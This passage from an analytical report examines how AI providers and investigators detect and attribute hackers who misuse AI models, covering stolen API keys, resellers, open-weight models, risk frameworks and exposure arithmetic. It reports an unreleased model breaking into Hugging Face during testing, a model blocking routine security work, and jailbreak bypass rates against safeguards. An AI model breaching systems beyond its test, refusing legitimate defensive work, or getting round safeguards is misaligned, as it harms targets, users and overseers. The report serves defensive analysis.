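The law limits what data a provider may keep and whom it may tell. European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services may volunteer the contents of messages to the government, with exceptions that include emergencies. The act's coverage of chatbot conversations is less settled than its coverage of email. A provider also cannot seize a server or make a hosting company reveal who rented it.

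How long an AI provider keeps conversations matters because useful tips often arrive late. The domain registration that exposed SandCat was ten years old when Kaspersky came across the group, and an AI company is unlikely to keep ordinary conversations for that long. Under agreements with some business customers, the provider stores no prompts after answering them. These limits protect millions of people who have done nothing wrong, but they mean a provider can't always check past conversations when a tip arrives.

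Each provider sees only its own service, so a group that uses two companies' models divides the evidence between them. Companies can partly fix this by sharing information. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how the company gave OpenAI information about servers that known hacking groups used, so that OpenAI could look for the same groups among its users. But companies still largely decide for themselves when to share. Anthropic, for example, says that it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

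### Stolen keys and resellers

Software usually reaches a hosted model with an API key, a kind of password that the provider also uses to bill the customer. If a hacker steals a key, the hacker's activity appears under that customer's account. Anthropic lists this "cover" as one of three things thieves gain, along with free computing and something to sell. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

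Companies now store such keys in many places. Microsoft (2026) describes attackers who broke into companies' AI systems and intercepted the credentials for AI providers as people entered them. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, took an AI vendor's keys and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

However, a stolen key hides the attacker's identity better than their activity. The provider still receives the prompts, and it can notice that a retailer's account is suddenly being used to break into websites. Anthropic could describe the hacktivist's targets and tools in detail even though the keys belonged to other people.

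Resellers create a different problem because they combine many customers' requests. UNC5673, a China-linked group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Pooling may mix several people's work in one account and spread one person's work across several, making it harder for a provider to recognise an operation and work out who is behind it. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests providers look for the network infrastructure these services use.

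A hacker who buys AI access through a reseller to hide from the provider has to trust the reseller. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to another model as if it were Claude, and also stole its customers' credentials. Anthropic would not have seen a hacker who bought from this group, since the requests never reached Claude, but the hacker would have exposed those requests and their credentials to other criminals.

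### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model gets no logs from people who run it themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to ban those users or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect, but people with the model's files can often undo that training easily.

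Some developers do little to stop their models from helping hackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, published those results.

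*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If a hacker did this on private machines, its developer, Z.ai, would have no log of it, and the first evidence might be an attack on a victim.

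Defenders can see more when hackers don't run the model themselves. Many people use open-weight models through paid online services, which have customers' payment records and may keep their prompts. A large model needs expensive hardware and somebody to maintain it, so weaker groups may depend on such services for longer than stronger ones. But the service may be in a country that won't cooperate with investigators.

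### How long the provider's view will last

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far open-weight models, which can be downloaded, lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) presented the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that October. If the lag stays the same, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 will reach an open-weight model in June or July 2027. A group that needs only this ability can then use it without any AI company watching.

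GTG-1002 ran its campaign through Claude in September 2025. A group could probably now repeat that work with a downloaded model, and Anthropic would see none of it. In AISI's simulated attacks, GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after it discovered the campaign.

Other estimates of the lag differ somewhat. AISI put it at four to seven months in mid-2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was as capable in cybersecurity as a closed model about four months older. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated a lag of only 93 days in December, but that was for general ability.

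The lag may also vary with the difficulty of the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 on offensive tasks but failed the hardest levels of a test of attack code. The provider may therefore be able to see the most difficult work for longer. Fasano and colleagues are less optimistic because they found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, five months after they first saw Claude Mythos Preview do so.

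These figures concern when a group could leave closed models, but many will stay longer. Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved people who kept using Claude while capable open-weight models were available. Lower prices give them some reason to switch. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, a state-linked group may care more about quality and convenience than about saving roughly $40 per attack by switching to GLM-5.2.

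Groups that think carefully about who can read their prompts have the most reason to stop using AI companies' services, so the groups that remain will tend to be careless. AI companies could then keep finding blunders even as the average group that uses AI becomes harder to find.

### Governments' own intelligence

AI changes what intelligence services can see less than what other defenders can see. The Dutch service that caught four GRU officers in The Hague would have caught them even if they had been using AI. But if AI lets three operators do the work of thirty, a foreign service has fewer people to recruit and fewer conversations to intercept. AI use also gives some governments new evidence, because they can legally compel AI companies in their own countries to hand over account records, and can compare these with intercepts that no company has. This helps the United States more than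 most countries, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, but it does not help against a Chinese group that uses a Chinese company's service.

### Talos's forensic workflow

Defenders can use language models too, and they have good reason to because AI-driven attackers leave behind so much evidence. Cisco Talos had about 15 gigabytes of data to read from UAT-10147's exposed server. Chen explains that the team first used ordinary scripts to list the files, standardize their timestamps, remove duplicate addresses and match each attack tool to its results log. The scripts also separated confirmed break-ins from unconfirmed successes reported by a scanning tool. This produced a structured summary of about one megabyte.

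The team then gave the summary to language models. The models were good at describing which systems the group had attacked, reconstructing a timeline and explaining why an attempt had failed. Researchers checked the results against the original files and separately ran any analysis code the models had written to see whether it worked.

The models were less reliable at judging what the group intended, predicting what it would do next and telling whether AI had written a particular file. Chen says these questions needed substantially more human review because the models were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions. Intent is also central to attribution, so the workflow saves the most time in the stages before attribution.

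A summary this short can also leave out useful evidence. A single username in a file path, like the "dajiba" that Talos found on the same server, may help an investigator more than thousands of lines of scanning results. If a script leaves out such a detail, it never reaches the model. Checking the model's findings against the original files will catch false statements but may not reveal an omission.

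## What the evidence means for the misuse threat model

A misuse threat model describes who might use an AI model to cause harm, how the model would help them, what harm would follow and what might stop them. AI companies use threat models to decide which capabilities need safeguards. Hackers' usual obstacles are the target's defences and their own lack of skill or staff. The risk of being identified may be another, and is the obstacle that better operational security would remove.

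### How current frameworks treat attackers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning the attacker could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. A weak group that used AI to match a strong one might cause net new harm, but stealing a ministry's email would almost never be severe enough to qualify.

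The framework has two thresholds for hacking, and neither distinguishes between novices, criminals and states. A model reaches "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

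OpenAI is rewriting this framework. It announced the change in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The old thresholds still applied in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach Critical.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, does mention operational security. It sorts hacking abilities into three tiers. The lowest includes "operational security guidance extending campaign longevity", alongside questions about publicly documented exploits. The second covers substantial help to small organisations, including with campaigns that consistently "avoid discovery", a phrase that could mean evading detection,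 hiding the operator or both.

Advice that anyone can look up reasonably belongs in the lowest tier. But agents registered domains and set up disposable servers for GTG-20006, and the tier's example does not clearly cover agents doing such work themselves.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which concerns catastrophes such as existential threats, has no threshold for hacking. For chemical and biological weapons, it distinguishes people with a basic technical background from teams with millions of dollars. Anthropic deals with hacking through other rules. Guru and colleagues describe safeguards that block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive, and a programme that lets verified defenders continue work that attackers might also do.

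In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. The NCSC expected most other groups to rely on commercial and open-source models. It also expected skilled criminals to get around safeguards and sell AI tools as a service, which would help novices, hackers for hire and hacktivists improve "from a low base".

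The NCSC also considered it highly likely that people working with AI would make hacking harder to identify and track unless defenders had effective AI too. It expected this mainly from skilled attackers. If so, the operational security gap could widen, because the groups that already hide well would gain the most.

Parts of the NCSC's forecast have held up poorly. It considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into AISI's hardened test network in every run. The undergraduates of GTG-10007 also did far more than the forecast suggested novices would. However, the test network had no security team, and people still choose the targets in the known campaigns.

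None of the companies' hacking thresholds counts the risk of identification as a restraint. This makes sense for an attack that causes a disaster in one day, since naming the attacker afterwards does not undo the damage, though a government might never order such an attack if it expected to be blamed. Spying campaigns last for months or years, so identifying the group partway through could also prevent some of the harm.

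### How volume affects exposure

Suppose each operation has a 5% chance of exposing the group, and exposures are independent. Ten operations give a 40% chance of at least one exposure, and fifty give a 92% chance. If a group uses AI to go from ten operations a year to fifty, it must cut the chance per operation to about 1%, a fifth of what it was, to keep its yearly risk at 40%. Nobody has shown that GREYVIBE, APT36 or MuddyWater improved by nearly that much.

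This calculation leaves out how much each exposure reveals. If several operations share a server or an agent's memory, a mistake in one may reveal them all. The table compares four ways of running fifty operations. Each operation has its own 5% chance of a mistake in the first three, while the only possible mistake in the fourth is leaving the shared server open.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one exposure | Operations revealed on average |
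|---|---|---|
| Separate servers and records | 92% | 2.5 |
| Five servers, each shared by ten operations | 92% | 20 |
| One agent memory covering all fifty | 92% | 46 |
| One shared server with a 5% chance of being open | 5% | 2.5 |

Sharing can therefore make exposures rarer but much worse. In the last row, the group usually avoids exposure, but one time in twenty all its operations are exposed. This kind of total exposure happened to the operator VULONE investigated, when a single open folder revealed all 66 operations.

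Shared memory can also cancel out the benefit of making fewer mistakes. Suppose a group cuts its chance of a mistake to 1% per operation but keeps all fifty operations in one agent's memory, so that a single mistake exposes them all. Investigators will then discover roughly 20 operations on average, compared with 2.5 for a group that has a 5% chance of a mistake but keeps its fifty operations separate.

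### Whether exposure restrains a state-linked group

State-linked hackers often carry on after exposure. ITG18 and Patchwork did, and whoever ran the Arizona server apparently kept using it for more than a year after CERT-UA's alert. The United States indicted the four GRU officers caught in The Hague, but Wired reported in 2023 that one of them, Evgenii Serebriakov, had taken command of Unit 74455, whose officers the United States had charged over Olympic Destroyer.

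An intelligence officer who stays in Russia has little to fear from an American court, and superiors may even treat an indictment as proof of good work. Exposed groups lose servers and malware, but AI makes these easier to replace. Suppose investigators take down a group's servers four times a year. If AI agents cut the time to rebuild from 30 days to three, the group would lose 12 days of work a year instead of 120.

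The best evidence for deterrence comes from China. FireEye, a security company, reported in 2016 that Chinese groups had been breaking into fewer foreign networks since mid-2014, around the time the United States indicted the five APT1 officers. But China was also reorganising its military and fighting corruption, so it is hard to say how much the indictments contributed. Chinese hacking also continued, as GTG-1002 shows.

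Deterrence may work better on the people AI brings into hacking than on career officers. A student who hopes to work abroad has more to lose from an indictment than a GRU officer does, and a criminal whom a government merely tolerates can lose its protection. But these people may be less aware of the risk. Evidence of successful deterrence would be hard to find, because someone who decides not to start hacking leaves no trace.

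Defenders can disrupt a hacking group even if it doesn't fear exposure. A MuddyWater operator pasted a server address into Gemini, and Google used it to disrupt the group's wider campaign. Victims can also change stolen passwords and close the flaw that let the attackers in. AI can rebuild a server quickly, but it can't restore the attackers' access without another successful attack.

The effects of exposing or disrupting a group may still be temporary. In February 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disabled a network of hundreds of home and office routers that GRU Unit 26165, also known as APT28, was using for espionage. Two years later, another APT28 campaign against such routers came to light. MuddyWater may have switched ransomware brands after an exposure, but it did not stop hacking.

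Well-hidden groups distort this record. Researchers may miss a group that improved its security after being exposed, or conclude that an indictment stopped a group that has only become harder to detect.

### Two accounts of the main danger

AI could make less skilled groups as hard to catch as skilled ones, or it could leave them visible but let them do more damage before anyone acts. These two dangers call for different responses.

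Suppose a group keeps operating until investigators expose it. If each operation carries a 5% chance of exposure, the first exposure comes at the twentieth operation on average, compared with the hundredth if the chance is 1%.

| Group | Operations a year | Chance of exposure per operation | Average time until someone stops it | Average operations by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 5% | 2.5 years | 25 |
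| More output only | 50 | 5% | 11 months | 45 |
| Better hidden only | 10 | 1% | 10.5 years | 105 |
| Both | 50 | 1% | 2.5 years | 125 |

Better hiding adds more operations in the long run, but slowly. The group in the third row needs more than ten years to reach 105 operations, while the group in the second row reaches 45 within a year. Investigators catch the second group sooner, but only because it completes its first twenty operations in five months.

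If someone stopped the group in the second row one month after exposure instead of six, it would complete about 24 operations, roughly as many as before AI. The same faster response would help much less against the group in the last row, which would still complete about 104. To stop that group earlier, investigators would need new ways to find it.

The calculation also assumes that exposure eventually stops a group. If it never does, the groups in the second and fourth rows both keep running fifty operations a year, and hiding makes little difference to the damage. The less exposure restrains a group, the more its output matters relative to its operational security.

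The evidence so far mostly supports the view that less skilled groups remain visible even when they use AI. GREYVIBE, APT36 and MuddyWater all used AI and kept making traceable mistakes. In the second half of their study, Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skill users asking Claude for help with live operations, and argued that these users were moving to riskier work without becoming more skilled. However, visible failures cannot rule out the possibility that AI helps weak groups hide, and the North Korean IT workers show that it can already help some people hide well. It would be sensible to plan mainly for greater output while continuing to look for signs of better hiding.

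### Safeguards and access checks

If output is the main danger, AI companies should concentrate on blocking attacks in progress. Refusals help, but a persistent attacker can get around them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of known kinds of tricks for getting past its safeguards, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten such tricks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. The nine or so failures would still give the company a reason to investigate the account.

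Fast monitoring is expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's closest monitoring of its own models adds about 20% to their computing costs and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI built this monitoring to catch misbehavior by the models, but a similar delay in detecting hackers would be too long if an intrusion moved as fast as the one at the internet provider.

If the main danger is that AI helps hacking groups hide better, AI companies should also watch for work that looks less harmful than malware, such as setting up relay networks or separate identities for each operation. Putting all operational security help in the lowest risk tier would then be a mistake. But refusing all of it would hurt journalists and dissidents, who have good reasons to hide. The best test is probably whether the model gives general advice or runs the infrastructure that hides a campaign.

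OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. This should work fairly well against careless groups, whose accounts are easier to flag, but a group that hides well would get the same access as any other unflagged user.

Identity checks could help with both dangers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a programme in which users must pass stricter checks to get models that refuse fewer security requests. A hacker who wants this access has to risk using a real name or maintain a convincing false identity. Less skilled groups might maintain one badly, although the North Korean workers have passed job interviews under false names. Hackers can also avoid the checks by stealing a verified user's account or using an open-weight model.

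The checks matter less if an attacker doesn't need the strongest model. OpenAI warns that "even capable mid-tier systems" can give attackers a meaningful advantage. Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that in the law firm's own tests, Anthropic's Fable model blocked routine security work that would not have helped an attacker.

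### Sharing information and protecting victims

Faster information sharing helps most against groups that defenders can still detect. OpenAI proposes that the US government set up a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others can exchange warnings. If a disposable server's address takes a week to reach other potential victims, the attackers may have already abandoned it.

To find better-hidden groups, investigators have to combine small clues over a longer period. OpenAI notes that attackers already spread their work across several models, accounts and platforms, and it wants AI companies to share signs of misuse through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies would also have to keep records for longer. Mishcon de Reya says Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for requests to Fable, which may be enough to spot an active attack but not to check a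 tip that arrives months later. Keeping every user's conversations for years would greatly reduce users' privacy and catch only a few more spies.

Publishing quickly helps victims of a fast-moving group protect themselves. But a detailed account of how investigators caught one group also gives the next a list of mistakes to avoid, which a language model could turn into automatic checks. ITG18 apparently ignored such a lesson, so for now the benefit of warning victims probably outweighs this risk. Investigators can still withhold a few details about how they identified the people involved.

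OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals from October 2026, would require both AI developers and the companies that host and run models to secure the systems they control. Including hosting companies is useful because they may have the only records of hackers who use open-weight models through a paid service. Securing a system doesn't include reporting who misuses it, so governments would also need clear rules on when a host should pass on evidence.

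Potential victims need much the same defences under either account. Mishcon de Reya cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The NCSC says the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in attacks has already shrunk to days. Fast patching and security products that monitor for suspicious behaviour help whether or not anyone identifies the attackers. Small hospitals and water utilities may lack the staff to do this themselves, so OpenAI wants to reach them through security companies and government-supported programmes.

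Victims' priorities differ most on record-keeping. A hospital gains little from knowing which agency attacked it, and should probably spend any extra money on patching. Foreign ministries and arms makers face the same spies repeatedly, so they have more reason to keep network logs for years and compare them with those of other victims.
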